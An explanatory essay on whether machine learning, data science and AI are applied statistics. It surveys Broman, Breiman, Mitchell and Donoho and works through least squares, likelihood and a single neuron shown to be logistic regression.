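# Is Machine Learning Just Applied Statistics? The Dispute over the Names "Data Science" and "AI"

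## The claim that machine learning is applied statistics, and the words in it

Machine learning is the part of computing that builds programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Statistics is the older discipline of collecting data and drawing conclusions from them under uncertainty. The two share much mathematics, and many statisticians hold that machine learning and the newer "data science" are applied statistics with a focus on large volumes of data. Others answer that a field takes its name from what its members do and aim to achieve, whatever methods they use.

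The statisticians' view has supporters in machine learning too. In the textbook *Deep Learning*, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville call their own subject "essentially a form of applied statistics", with more emphasis on using computers to estimate complicated functions and less on proving confidence intervals around them. The statistician Jerry Brunner quotes that passage near the start of his University of Toronto lecture slides, *Machine Learning Basics* (2018). The Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians, went further in the title of its position paper, *AI is Statistics* (2026). In a footnote, the Society grants that artificial intelligence (AI) also draws heavily on linear algebra, calculus, numerical optimisation and computer science. Everett (2026), the Society's head of policy, wrote in *Quarterly Policy Blog* that the paper was meant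 to make a provocative case that would start conversations.

Some objections to this view are not about names. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recalls a joking glossary from the 1990s in which the statistician Rob Tibshirani matched machine learning terms with statistical ones. The essay concedes that the glossary has some truth to it, but holds that a purely statistical view misses crucial aspects of the success of deep learning. Deep learning is machine learning that uses many-layered networks of simple connected units ("neural networks").

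### What the words cover

People disagree about how much "statistics" covers. On a narrow reading, it is the development of formal methods for drawing conclusions from samples. On a broad reading, it also includes designing the study, cleaning and plotting the data, writing the software and explaining the result. Broman (2016), in *I am a data scientist*, accused academic statisticians of neglecting the broad reading. If all data analysis is statistics by definition, as Broman (2013) once maintained in *Data science is statistics*, then the claim that machine learning is applied statistics needs hardly any further argument.

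"Applied statistics" usually means the use of statistical methods on problems from science, industry or government. The editors of the Royal Statistical Society's *Journal Series C*, subtitled "Applied Statistics", ask for papers in which the application is central and motivates the work. Much machine learning research would not fit that description, because the researchers propose a general method and try it on standard datasets. People who call machine learning applied statistics generally mean, more loosely, that it puts statistical ideas to practical use.

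The opening chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, *Introduction*, explains machine learning by contrasting it with a shopping site's program, which follows the same business logic however many orders it processes, until its developers rewrite the code. A machine learning algorithm performs better as it accumulates experience, usually in the form of data. The definition that Brunner quotes from Goodfellow and colleagues is more exact: a program learns from experience *E*, with respect to tasks *T* and a performance measure *P*, if its performance at *T*, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives "machine learning" two meanings, a program that trains a model from data and the field that studies such programs. Much of the dispute arises because people switch between these two meanings.

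"Data science" covers the work of obtaining, preparing, analysing and using data, including the computing that this needs. It is also a job title and the name of a degree. Writers disagree about how it stands to its neighbours:

- Friedrich, Antes and colleagues (2020), in *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?*, report the usual view of it as an intersection of computer science, statistics and whatever discipline the data come from, tied to no particular methods or size of dataset.
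- *Data Science* (2025) describes the traditional view as the reverse, a superset of statistics, machine learning and computer science, and cites the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's opinion that it is an ecosystem and not a discipline at all.
- Carmichael and Marron (2018), in *Data Science vs. Statistics*, note that people often understand it as a broader, more task-driven and more computational version of statistics.

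"Artificial intelligence" has the least settled meaning of these terms. It has been used since 1955 for attempts to make machines do what people think needs intelligence, and most of what is now called AI is machine learning. Friedrich and colleagues find no single definition of AI or of machine learning. They limit their paper to systems that learn from data and leave aside the many areas of AI in which programs draw conclusions from symbols. Excluding those programs makes the claim that "AI is statistics" far easier to defend.

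Teachers may draw the boundaries between these terms differently from people in industry. In *Reflections on the Future of Statistics Education in a Technological Era*, Alexander, Gaskell and Davies (2026) reserve "AI" for methods based on neural networks, and "machine learning" for other modelling approaches that statistics courses have not traditionally included. Ordinary linear regression is not machine learning by that rule, but Google lists it as a type of machine learning model. Alexander and colleagues offer these as working definitions and doubt that rigid boundaries would help anybody.

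### Fitting a line to house prices

Take three invented house sales: 50 square metres for €200,000, 100 for €300,000 and 150 for €460,000. A *model*, as machine learning researchers use the word, is a rule with adjustable numbers that turns an input into a guess. Here the rule is a straight line:

price = *w* × area + *b*

The adjustable numbers *w* and *b* are the *parameters*. *Fitting* the model means choosing their values using the data. Machine learning researchers call this training or learning, and statisticians call it estimation.

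To choose between lines, we need a *loss function*, which measures how wrong each line is. A common one squares each miss and adds up the squares. In thousands of euros, the line with *w* = 2.5 and *b* = 70 misses the three prices by 5, 20 and 15, for a loss of 650. The line with *w* = 2.6 and *b* = 60 misses by 10, 20 and 10, for a loss of 600, and no other straight line does better. The fitted model therefore prices a house at €60,000 plus €2,600 per square metre.

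A formula directly gives the best parameter values for a line. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* explains that with millions or billions of parameters the formula takes far too much computation, and that no such formula exists for networks with several nonlinear layers. Large models instead use stochastic gradient descent, in which the computer starts from initial values, uses a small random batch of examples to work out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, takes a short step, and repeats. Brunner commented that "learning" in the textbook's regression example is "definitely estimation, or at least curve fitting".

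Squaring the misses may look arbitrary, and *likelihood* supplies a reason for it. The likelihood is the probability (for a continuous quantity such as price, the probability density) that a model gives to the data actually observed, seen as a function of the parameters. To compute one, the line needs an assumption about how real prices scatter around it. Suppose that each price equals the line's value plus independent random noise from a bell-shaped normal distribution with variance σ². For *n* sales, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is then

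(*n*/2) log(2πσ²) + (1/(2σ²)) × Σ (price − *w* × area − *b*)²

The left-hand term does not contain *w* or *b*, and the right-hand term is the sum of squared misses times a positive constant. So for any σ², the line that minimizes the squared loss also makes the observed prices most probable.

Other assumptions about noise lead to other losses. If large errors are more common than the normal distribution allows, the same calculation can be done with the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The result is absolute loss, which adds up the sizes of the errors without squaring them. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the difference with twenty points that lie exactly on a line of slope 2, except for one whose value was mistyped as 10,000. Squared loss gives a fitted slope of 22.88, while absolute loss still gives 2.00.

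A small loss on the *training data*, the examples used for fitting, does not guarantee good guesses about new cases. Suppose a fourth house, of 120 square metres, sells for €390,000 and was not used in the fitting. The straight line's guess is €372,000, which is €18,000 too low. A parabola has three parameters, so it can pass through all three training points with no loss, but its guess for the fourth house is about €357,000, or about €33,000 too low. Fitting the quirks of the training data at the expense of new cases is called overfitting, and the usual guard against it is *held-out data*, examples kept back for testing. Researchers often keep back another portion, the validation set, for choosing between candidate models, so that the final test data play no part in that choice.

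The example also separates *prediction* from *inference*. Prediction is guessing the price of the fourth house, and it is judged by accuracy on houses outside the training data. Inference is learning about the process or population behind the sales, with a statement of uncertainty. Here that means estimating how much an extra square metre adds to prices in this market and how uncertain that estimate is. The best estimate is €2,600, but with only three sales, the standard 95% confidence interval (a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples) runs from about minus €1,800 to plus €7,000. Although the line came within 5% of the fourth price, this interval includes zero, so the same data cannot rule out that floor area makes no difference to price.

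Many people use this distinction to separate the two fields. Dive into Deep Learning's *Statistics* assigns inference to statistics and accurate prediction to machine learning. But this is more a difference of emphasis than a clean division. Brunner's slides include the textbook's account of machine learning researchers using 95% confidence intervals to decide which of two algorithms is better. Alexander and colleagues reject the related idea that statistics is causal while machine learning is predictive, because many modern methods blur that distinction.

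Statisticians and machine learning researchers sometimes use different words for the same thing. Statisticians say "case" and "variable" where machine learning researchers say "example" and "feature". Other words are shared but differ in meaning. To a statistician, a model is a set of assertions that implies a probability distribution for the data, so the house-price line is a model only together with its assumption about noise. The most confusing term is "inference". In machine learning it means running a trained model on new inputs, which is close to what a statistician would call prediction. Google warns about this difference in its entry for the term, and *Word of the week inference and confidence* compares the two senses. In arguments about where statistics ends, the word normally has its statistical sense.

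All of these ideas apply to large problems too. The Royal Statistical Society describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as complex statistical models that find patterns in vast quantities of text and use them to repeatedly predict the next word. Predicting the next word from the preceding text is like predicting the price from the floor area.

### Three claims in one sentence

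Someone who calls machine learning "just statistics" may mean any of three things. The *claim about methods* is that machine learning uses the same mathematics and procedures as statistics. The *claim about the field* is that machine learning, or data science, belongs to the discipline of statistics. The *claim about names* is that the new names describe nothing new and that nobody should have adopted them.

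Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares, the method behind the house-price line, in 1805 as a way to determine the orbits of comets. Carl Friedrich Gauss had used it in 1801 to find the dwarf planet Ceres again after it disappeared in the sun's glare, and in 1809 he justified it by assuming normally distributed errors. An astronomer who fits an orbit by least squares uses the same procedure as a statistician who fits house prices, so the claim about methods is true for that work. It does not follow that astronomy is a branch of statistics, or that the word "astronomy" is superfluous. Sharing a method is therefore not enough to make one field part of another. Whether machine learning is part of statistics is a separate question, because astronomers fit curves to learn about the sky, while in machine learning the fitting is itself the object of study.

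Statisticians use the same separation to defend their field's independence. The British Academy's *What is statistics* points out that surveying, accountancy, physics and economics all use mathematical tools, yet nobody considers them part of mathematics, and it argues that statistics should be seen the same way. It also describes statistics as central to data science and statistical concepts as central to machine learning.

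Methods are scattered across fields in published research in much the same way. *From inference to prediction* (2026) placed 255 machine learning techniques on a map of scientific disciplines, based on the centre of each technique's meaning in work from 1990 to 2025. Deep learning and neural networks fell beside computer science. Two kinds of regression on the same list fell away from where machine learning researchers sit. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, was near medicine, and linear regression was between the physical and the life sciences.

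People who see the field as statistics can also accept new names for it. Carmichael and Marron regard learning from data as the traditional business of statistics but still find "data science" a useful term, which they trace to statisticians dissatisfied with a narrow view of data analysis. Flynn (2026), in *RWDS Big Questions*, reports on a panel that opened with the familiar joke about putting a new frame around statistics and calling it AI. The panellists thought many jobs with the new titles were deeply statistical, but they took the relabelling as a natural part of how fields evolve and advised against identifying too closely with any job title. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) calls AI "applied statistics at scale", then credits statistics with the "what and why" of learning and computer science with the "how". This is a strong claim about the field's methods but a much weaker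 one about which discipline owns it.

Each claim needs different evidence. Mathematical derivations and tests of rival models on the same data can show how far the methods agree, but they cannot show which discipline a researcher belongs to. For that, it helps to look at what people in each field work on, whom they cite, what degrees they take and what jobs they hold, and to compare other fields that borrowed statistical tools. The question also requires some argument about what makes a body of work a single field. The claim about names depends on historical documents, which record why people chose the words, and on experiments and legal definitions, which show whether the choice of word changes anything.

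## Arguments over whether method or practice defines a field

Statisticians who say that data science belongs to their field usually appeal to method. Karl Broman, a biostatistician at the University of Wisconsin, put the case in a few lines in 2013. In *Data science is statistics*, he wrote that anyone who analyses data is doing statistics, and that calling the work data science, informatics or analytics does not change this. Set out in steps, with a premise that Broman left unstated, the argument runs as follows:

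1. People work in the field whose method they use.
2. Analysing data is the method of statistics.
3. Data scientists analyse data.
4. So data scientists work in the field of statistics.

Without the first step, the other two show only that data scientists use statistical methods, which few people deny.

Broman supported the argument by comparing it to physics, where people who do mathematics call it mathematics, not "number science". That is the right name for the activity, but the physicist still works in physics, just as an astronomer who fits an orbit by least squares still works in astronomy. If the argument's first step were right, much of theoretical physics would be a branch of mathematics. The comparison therefore supports the claim about methods but weakens the claim about the field.

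Broman may have cared more about the name than about the field. Physicists have no special word for the mathematics they do, and he saw no need for a new word for data analysis. This is a fair objection to someone who fits a regression, calls it data science and denies that it is statistics. It is a weaker objection to "data science" as the name of an occupation, because "physics" also names an occupation that combines a lot of mathematics with other work.

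A defender of Broman can answer that physics has its own subject, since there would still be magnets and stars to explain without mathematics. It is harder to say what would remain of data science without statistics. The obvious candidates are databases, data cleaning, programming and presenting results, but Broman already counted most of those as statistics.

### How much "statistics" can include

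Broman said that statistics needed a broad definition, because counting one kind of data analysis as statistics and another as something else would leave no room for innovation. Three years later, in *I am a data scientist*, he listed what a good statistician attends to: the scientific context, study design, organising and cleaning the data, plotting and exploring them, formal inference, communication, software, and "actually answering real questions".

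By then he had accepted the name he once opposed. He admitted that most people did not define statistics as he did. When he said "data science", he could better trust listeners to know he meant the whole list. The term also covered computer scientists in computational biology, whom he had come to see as "really just like me" apart from their tools.

Broman had changed his mind about the name but hardly at all about the field. He still thought a new term should have been unnecessary, and he still introduced himself as a statistician. He changed his mind mainly because of what listeners understand by a word, which statisticians cannot alter merely by defining their subject more broadly.

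The claim that data science is part of statistics also faces a problem whether "statistics" is read broadly or narrowly. If the term is read broadly, the claim is true by definition, so no discovery about what data scientists do could count against it, and much of accountancy, epidemiology and experimental physics becomes part of statistics too. If it is read narrowly, the claim is false, because data scientists do a great deal besides formal inference.

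In *The Identity of Statistics in Data Science*, Tommy Jones blames the "everything data" definition for much of statisticians' anxiety about their future. Jones, a director of data science writing in the American Statistical Association's magazine, looked at what graduate programmes require. Most have a core of probability theory, theoretical statistics and linear models, while courses in databases or high-performance computing vary widely and are sometimes missing. He concluded that statisticians learn to quantify uncertainty well but manage data badly. He describes data science as supply chain management for "data products", starting with a real-world problem and ending with a report, a decision or a piece of software. Jones gave his impression of the curricula rather than a count, but Broman's complaints about academic statistics are consistent with his conclusion.

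Some people want to use both definitions at once. In *Statistical science in the world of big data*, Nancy Reid (2018) reports that the statistician Jenny Bryan pointed out a contradiction between two statements in a 2015 talk: "statistics is 'just' data science" and "data wrangling is not statistics". Wrangling means getting messy data into a usable form, and it is a large part of data science. If the two fields are the same, then wrangling is statistics, and a department cannot claim data science as its own while dismissing wrangling as lesser work. Reid, herself a statistician, used the point to explain why she disagreed with colleagues who wanted statistics departments to rename themselves. The argument applies only to people who claim data science for statistics but exclude wrangling, so it does not refute Broman, who had data cleaning on his list.

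Carmichael and Marron accept the broad definition. They equate data science with what the statistician John Chambers in 1993 called "greater statistics", meaning everything related to learning from data, as opposed to "lesser statistics", the specialised methods in textbooks, journals and doctoral theses. They think the joke that data science is "statistics on a Mac" misses the point, because cheaper data and computing have made once-specialised areas such as visualisation and statistical software far more valuable.

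This position is consistent, but it is partly a recommendation about what statistics ought to become. Carmichael and Marron also grant that computer scientists may see data science differently, with more weight on machine learning, storage and large-scale computation. Computer scientists could define their own subject just as broadly and include the same work, so a broad definition cannot be used to settle which field the work belongs to.

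An intermediate definition treats statistics as collecting data and drawing conclusions under uncertainty, which includes study design and exploratory plots but not running a database. Under this definition, data science overlaps with statistics to a degree that depends on the job. Jeff Leek (2013) made a similar argument in reply to Broman in *Data science only poses a threat to (bio)statistics if we don’t adapt*. He identified four uses of "data science": a marketing term for services that companies already sold, a new name for business analytics, the engineering of very large datasets, and a replacement for "statistics". Only the last use refers to exactly what statisticians do, and he thought a minority of people used the term that way.

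### Breiman's two cultures

Practice may distinguish the fields even if method does not. The best-known account of such a difference is by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes nature as a black box, with input variables going in and responses coming out. Analysts in the "data modeling" culture assume a random process inside the box, such as a straight line plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Analysts in the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts the responses well, judging it by its accuracy on test data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which also included many people in other fields.

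One of Breiman's consulting projects shows how the algorithmic culture works. In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a computer could detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into. Breiman had spectra for 30,000 compounds of known structure and set aside 5,000 for testing. The standard statistical methods were hard to adapt because the spectra differed in length, so he wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that could apply to any spectrum and had an algorithm arrange them into a decision tree. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

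Breiman thought such models were often an illusion. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression. Many of the resulting models may fit within 1% of the best one, and each implies that different variables matter. An analyst who reports only one of them, with confidence intervals, is describing a model that may not match nature.

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* divides statisticians by whether they model the inside of the "box", the unknown process that turns inputs into responses. When the statistician Emanuel Parzen objected that statistics had many cultures, Leo Breiman answered that this division was clear. People often retell the paper as a contrast between prediction and inference. David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* describes the cultures by their allegiance to one goal or the other, and changes Breiman's word "information"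 to "inference". But Breiman argued that algorithmic models could also give more reliable information about how inputs relate to responses, so two statisticians with the same goal can belong to different cultures.

The journal printed replies from two of the most eminent statisticians of the time. One of them, David Cox, disagreed with the paper's main argument. He wanted to start from a scientific question rather than from data, and he did not think closeness of fit should be the main reason for choosing a model. He accepted that a black box might do better at short-term economic forecasting. But people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change with 10% fewer medical X-rays, and he thought those predictions required some understanding of the process.

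Bradley Efron thought that Breiman overstated both the role of prediction and statisticians' lack of interest in it. He said that the prediction culture around Stanford was much larger than 2%. He also questioned Breiman's contrast, since testing whether drug A beats drug B means predicting what would happen if all possible patients took them. But he thought prediction alone was "only occasionally sufficient", because most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, interprets Cox's and Efron's replies as objections that Breiman had left out causation. Twenty years after the exchange, Robert Kass again sided with Cox and Efron, writing in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole.

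Despite this disagreement, nobody in the exchange wanted to exclude algorithmic work from statistics. Cox wrote that it would be "impoverished and extremely unhistorical" to do so because the work had no explicit basis in probability. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, reported that engineers and operations researchers there had worked in the algorithmic way since the 1960s, and he called such modelling "a very important area of statistics". Breiman wrote as a statistician about what "our field" should do. Statisticians thus saw the difference between the cultures as one within their own discipline, which had contained such differences before. Bayesian and frequentist statisticians, for example, share departments even though they disagree about what a probability is.

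The paper's evidence for a separate field is in Breiman's description of the people. He wrote that a new research community formed around neural networks and decision trees in the mid-1980s. It consisted of young computer scientists, physicists and engineers "plus a few aging statisticians". They had their own conference and journal, and they worked on problems such as speech and handwriting recognition, for which data models were plainly unsuitable. A community with its own meetings, journals and favourite problems looks much more like a field than the black-box approach does, since anybody can adopt that approach.

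Statisticians did not settle the argument in 2001. In *Comments on Leo Breiman’s paper “Statistical Modeling”*, Bradic and Zhu (2021) recalled that the profession had responded with some scepticism and "plenty of disbelief", and thought that deep learning had left it facing the same choice again. Efron had returned to the subject in 2020 in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, where Breiman had once complained that estimates of predictive accuracy were rare.

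### Defining a field by its questions

In his 2006 essay "The Discipline of Machine Learning", the computer scientist Tom Mitchell instead distinguished fields by the questions their researchers ask. Computer scientists ask how to build machines that solve problems, and which problems are tractable at all. Statisticians ask what they can infer from data and a set of modelling assumptions, and how reliably. Machine learning researchers ask how to get computers to program themselves from experience and some initial structure. Mitchell called machine learning a natural outgrowth of computer science and statistics, but thought its question was distinct from theirs.

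A statistician fitting the house-price line to three sales wants to know how uncertain the price of an extra square metre is. Engineers at a property website that receives thousands of sales a day need to know which old sales the program can discard, how the price estimator should work with the part of the site that reads photographs, and whether each update will finish before the next one is due. Mitchell's extra concerns for machine learning are of this kind: how to store, index, retrieve and merge data, how to coordinate several learning tasks in a larger system, and what is computationally feasible.

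The statistician William Cleveland (2005), in *Learning from Data*, had recently taken a different view of the same two groups. He agreed that statisticians and data-oriented computer scientists worked on different topics, but he held that their research had the same goals, to improve the theory, methods, models and systems for studying data. The disagreement is partly about the level of detail at which the groups are compared. Physicists and chemists, for example, both want to understand matter, but that shared goal does not make them one discipline. Cleveland wanted the two groups to collaborate closely, which did not require deciding whether they were one field.

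Cleveland's summary shows that Mitchell's test defines statistics too narrowly. The test leaves out the design of experiments, which statisticians have always regarded as theirs, and Broman's definition also counts the organising of data as statistics. So some of the contrast comes from Mitchell's choice of definition. The contrast is strongest in what each field produces. A statistical study normally ends in a conclusion that somebody can read, while Mitchell's researchers want a program that does something and gets better at it. The fields overlap even here, since statisticians also write software and study experiments in which earlier results determine the next step. But a difference in what people are trying to produce is a better reason for separating fields than a difference in attitude towards models.

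The argument about ownership can also be made in reverse. *A statistical perspective on data mining*, by the IBM researchers Hosking, Pednault and Sudan, listed classical statistics as one of three approaches to machine learning, alongside two mathematical theories of learning that had developed largely independently. If machine learning is defined by its aim, statistics is one way to achieve it, and the shared methods that led Broman to include data science in statistics would place part of statistics inside machine learning.

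Reid was more willing than many of her colleagues to accept machine learning as separate, calling it "a distinct sub-field of computer science with a clear research agenda". She found data science much harder to define because it was unclear whether it was something one studies or something one does. Mitchell's kind of test is therefore more useful for machine learning than for data science, which has degrees and job titles but less agreement about its research questions.

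### The common task framework

Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thought that Breiman had missed the main reason for the success of the predictive culture. In *50 Years of Data Science*, published in 2017, he located it in the way researchers organise their competition. He took the idea and its name, the *common task framework*, from the linguist Mark Liberman. It has three ingredients:

- a public training dataset, with the correct answer for each example;
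- a set of competitors who all try to derive a prediction rule from those data;
- a referee who runs each submitted rule on hidden test data and reports its score automatically.

Because the test data are hidden, competitors gain nothing by memorising the training examples. They also do not need to agree about theory, because the referee scores every entry in the same way, whether the team started from a linguistic theory, a probability model or a hunch. Many people can work on a problem at once and quickly see which changes help.

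Liberman traced the framework to the failure of an earlier style of research. In the 1960s, the engineer John Pierce reviewed American work on machine translation and thought the glamour of linguistic theory had distracted researchers from how badly their systems translated. His criticism ended almost all of the funding. A team at IBM later made progress using Canadian government documents in both English and French, and by the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had adopted the framework for machine translation. DARPA later used versions of the framework for fingerprints, speaker identification and many other problems. In Liberman's experience, error rates on a common task fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, and most of the progress comes from many small improvements.

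Donoho concluded that machine learning had succeeded in essentially those areas where researchers applied the framework systematically. He could not remember seeing it featured at any major statistics conference, and he thought it was the idea from machine learning that statisticians' training most lacked. His memory is limited evidence, but he was well placed to notice and had no motive to make his own discipline look backward. If he was right, the two communities did differ at the time.

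The difference did not have to last, because the framework is a way of running research that statisticians could also use, and Donoho described it to them so that they would. Bob Bell, a statistician from AT&T, was on the team that won the best-known contest of this kind, a million-dollar competition to predict how Netflix customers would rate films.

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023; journal version 2024), Donoho attributed the recent speed of progress in AI to a combination of three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and setting challenges with public scores. When all three take almost no effort, a researcher can hear of a result, rerun the experiment within minutes, change something and post a new score for others to try to beat. Donoho called this "frictionless reproducibility".

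He argued from cases in which one practice is missing. Researchers who share data and code but set no challenge have no agreed measure to improve, as in much exploratory data analysis. The Netflix contestants had data and a score, but teams generally did not share their code, so they could not easily build on one another's work. In medicine, a team may publish its algorithm and results while the patient records stay private, so other researchers have no common dataset.

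On this account, deep learning was almost incidental. Its rise began when it won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and Donoho argued that if another method had won, it might have improved in much the same way. He pointed out that challenges had driven progress on fingerprints, voices and text for decades with older techniques. But his argument assumes that the other method would have attracted the same investment, which he put at thousands of highly paid researchers and billions of dollars of computing. That investment could instead explain the speed of progress, as could the nature of the problems, since challenges are easiest to set up where answers are easy to score. Donoho also admitted that only some of the large companies follow the practices. If the secretive companies progress as fast as the open ones, sharing cannot be the main cause.

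Donoho's examples also show that the practices do not belong to one field. For three decades, biologists have held contests to predict the structure of proteins. Stephen Ruberg and colleagues set a challenge for methods that find subgroups of patients in clinical trials, with a first prize of $30,000, and more than 100 competitors entered. The organisers generated artificial data, so they knew the true subgroups and could score how well each entrant recovered them. The challenge applied the common task format to inference, which people often name as the mark of statistics. Donoho said only that machine learning researchers had gone furthest in adopting these practices. That may explain why their field moved quickly, but another field would not become machine learning by adopting them.

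### Competition for territory

Sociologists have studied why people argue about the limits of their disciplines. In 1983, Thomas Gieryn introduced the term *boundary work* for arguments that draw the limits of science to gain authority or resources, or to protect scientists' independence. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and rested on experiment when he compared it with religion, but stressed theory and the disinterested search for truth when he compared it with the work of engineers. Both descriptions had some basis, and Tyndall chose between them according to which rival he was comparing science with.

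Bryan's contradiction fits this pattern. Statisticians have reason to describe their subject as everything to do with data when universities and companies are funding data science, and as mathematical theory when they are deciding which work deserves a doctorate or a place in a leading journal. The profession will therefore tend to use both descriptions.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued more broadly that professions compete for jurisdiction, his term for control over a kind of work, and that one profession's gain is usually a neighbour's loss. When new technology creates or changes tasks, nearby professions try to show that their own abstract knowledge covers them. Leek's explanation for the rise of data scientists is similar, since it describes work that statisticians left for others to take. He wrote that many statisticians preferred "clean hands", waiting for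 somebody else to extract and format the data, and often acted as referees who criticised a study instead of helping to finish it.

The competition was real. In *Statistics Losing Ground to Computer Science*, Norman Matloff described statisticians' fear that computer science was eclipsing them, and saw a sign of it in the new terms coming largely from computer scientists. Matloff had moved from a statistics department to a computer science one. Donoho gives the example of the University of Michigan, which in 2015 announced a $100 million data science initiative and plans to hire 35 academics. The named leaders came from engineering and medicine, and of the more than 20 speakers at the opening symposium, one was from the statistics department. Members of the university then told Donoho that statisticians had been heavily involved in the planning. The statisticians had a share of the work but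 much less of the public credit, and Abbott treated work and public credit as separate things that a profession can win or lose.

These theories explain why the dispute intensified when new money and jobs appeared, and why definitions of statistics broadened at the same time, but they do not establish who is right about the methods. A statistician who hopes to win funding by calling machine learning statistics may still be correct about the mathematics. The same caution applies to Mitchell, who was leading Carnegie Mellon's new Machine Learning Department when he argued that machine learning was a discipline in its own right.

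Even if machine learning's methods are statistical, it may not belong to the field of statistics, because a discipline consists partly of its departments, degrees, journals and jobs. If computer science departments train most machine learning researchers and run their conferences, that is a reason to place the field in computer science, even if statisticians could have done the same work.

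## Mathematics that statistics and machine learning share, and where it stops

The claim about methods is easier to check than the claim about the field, because anyone can write down what a statistician and a machine learning engineer each compute and compare the two. For the smallest possible neural network, the two computations match exactly.

### One neuron

Researchers call each unit of a neural network a neuron. Suppose an estate agent wants the probability *p* that a house will sell within a month, given *x*, the number of viewings in its first week. A neuron with this one input computes

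*z* = *w* × *x* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

where exp(−*z*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −*z*. The second formula is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameters are *w*, the weight, and *b*, the bias.

Logistic regression, which David Cox set out for statisticians in 1958, starts from the odds of a sale, *p*/(1 − *p*), and assumes that their logarithm lies on a straight line:

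log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w* × *x* + *b*

Solving this equation for *p* gives the neuron's formula, so the models are the same. It remains to compare how people fit them.

Write *y* = 1 for a house that sold in time and *y* = 0 for one that did not. The model gives a sale the probability *p* and a failure to sell the probability 1 − *p*. If the houses are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, one for each house. Its negative logarithm is

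−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Machine learning researchers call this the cross-entropy loss. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook on language technology, derives it from the likelihood in the same way. The parameters that minimize the cross-entropy are therefore the maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed outcomes most probable.

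Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. For one house, the slope of the loss with respect to *p* is (*p* − *y*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the slope of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*). When we multiply these two slopes, *p*(1 − *p*) cancels and leaves *p* − *y*, which is the slope for the bias. The slope for the weight is (*p* − *y*) × *x*.

Take a house that had two viewings and sold within the month, so *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, and start from *w* = 0.8 and *b* = −1. One step of training goes as follows:

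1. The neuron computes *z* = 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, which gives *p* = 0.646.
2. The loss is −log 0.646 = 0.437.
3. The slopes are (0.646 − 1) × 2 = −0.709 for the weight and −0.354 for the bias.
4. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises to 0.871 and *b* to −0.965.

With the new parameters *p* is 0.685, and the loss falls to 0.378.

Statistical software usually fits a logistic regression by Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and needs fewer steps. Both methods approach the same answer, because the loss in logistic regression has at most one minimum. With only a single house, the loss has no minimum, so further steps push *p* ever closer to 1 and the parameters grow without limit. Real datasets usually contain enough exceptions, such as popular houses that failed to sell, to prevent this. Cheng Peng's notes for a data science course introduce the single-layer network under the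 heading "Rebranding Logistic Regression", which is a fair description of that network.

### More classes and more layers

The neuron is one example of a wider match between neural networks and statistical models. In 1972, the statisticians John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn described generalized linear models, which combine a weighted sum of the inputs with a chosen probability distribution for the outcome and a function that links the two. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) matches each of the usual output layers of neural networks to such a model. A normal distribution leads to a linear output with squared loss, and a yes-or-no outcome leads to the sigmoid with cross-entropy. In both cases, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the prediction minus the outcome, times the input.

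For an outcome with more than two classes, the network computes a score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, this is multinomial logistic regression, and minimising the cross-entropy again maximises the likelihood. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so many sets of weights give identical predictions. Statisticians usually remove this ambiguity by fixing one class's score at zero so that they can interpret the weights, while engineers who want only the predictions can leave it in.

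Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next. Jurafsky and Martin describe such a network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats each neuron as a logistic regression on transformed inputs. The statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman wrote in their textbook that neural networks "are just nonlinear statistical models" (quoted in *Machine Learning Construction*, 2019).

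Describing a neural network as stacked logistic regressions gets the arithmetic right but is misleading about the statistics. A logistic regression is fitted to data that contain the outcome it predicts. The data contain no outcomes for the neurons in the middle layers, and those neurons involve no chance because the same inputs always give the same output. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) describes the network as "only probabilistic at the very end". Instead of the sigmoid, many current networks use a function in the middle layers that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and its output is not a probability.

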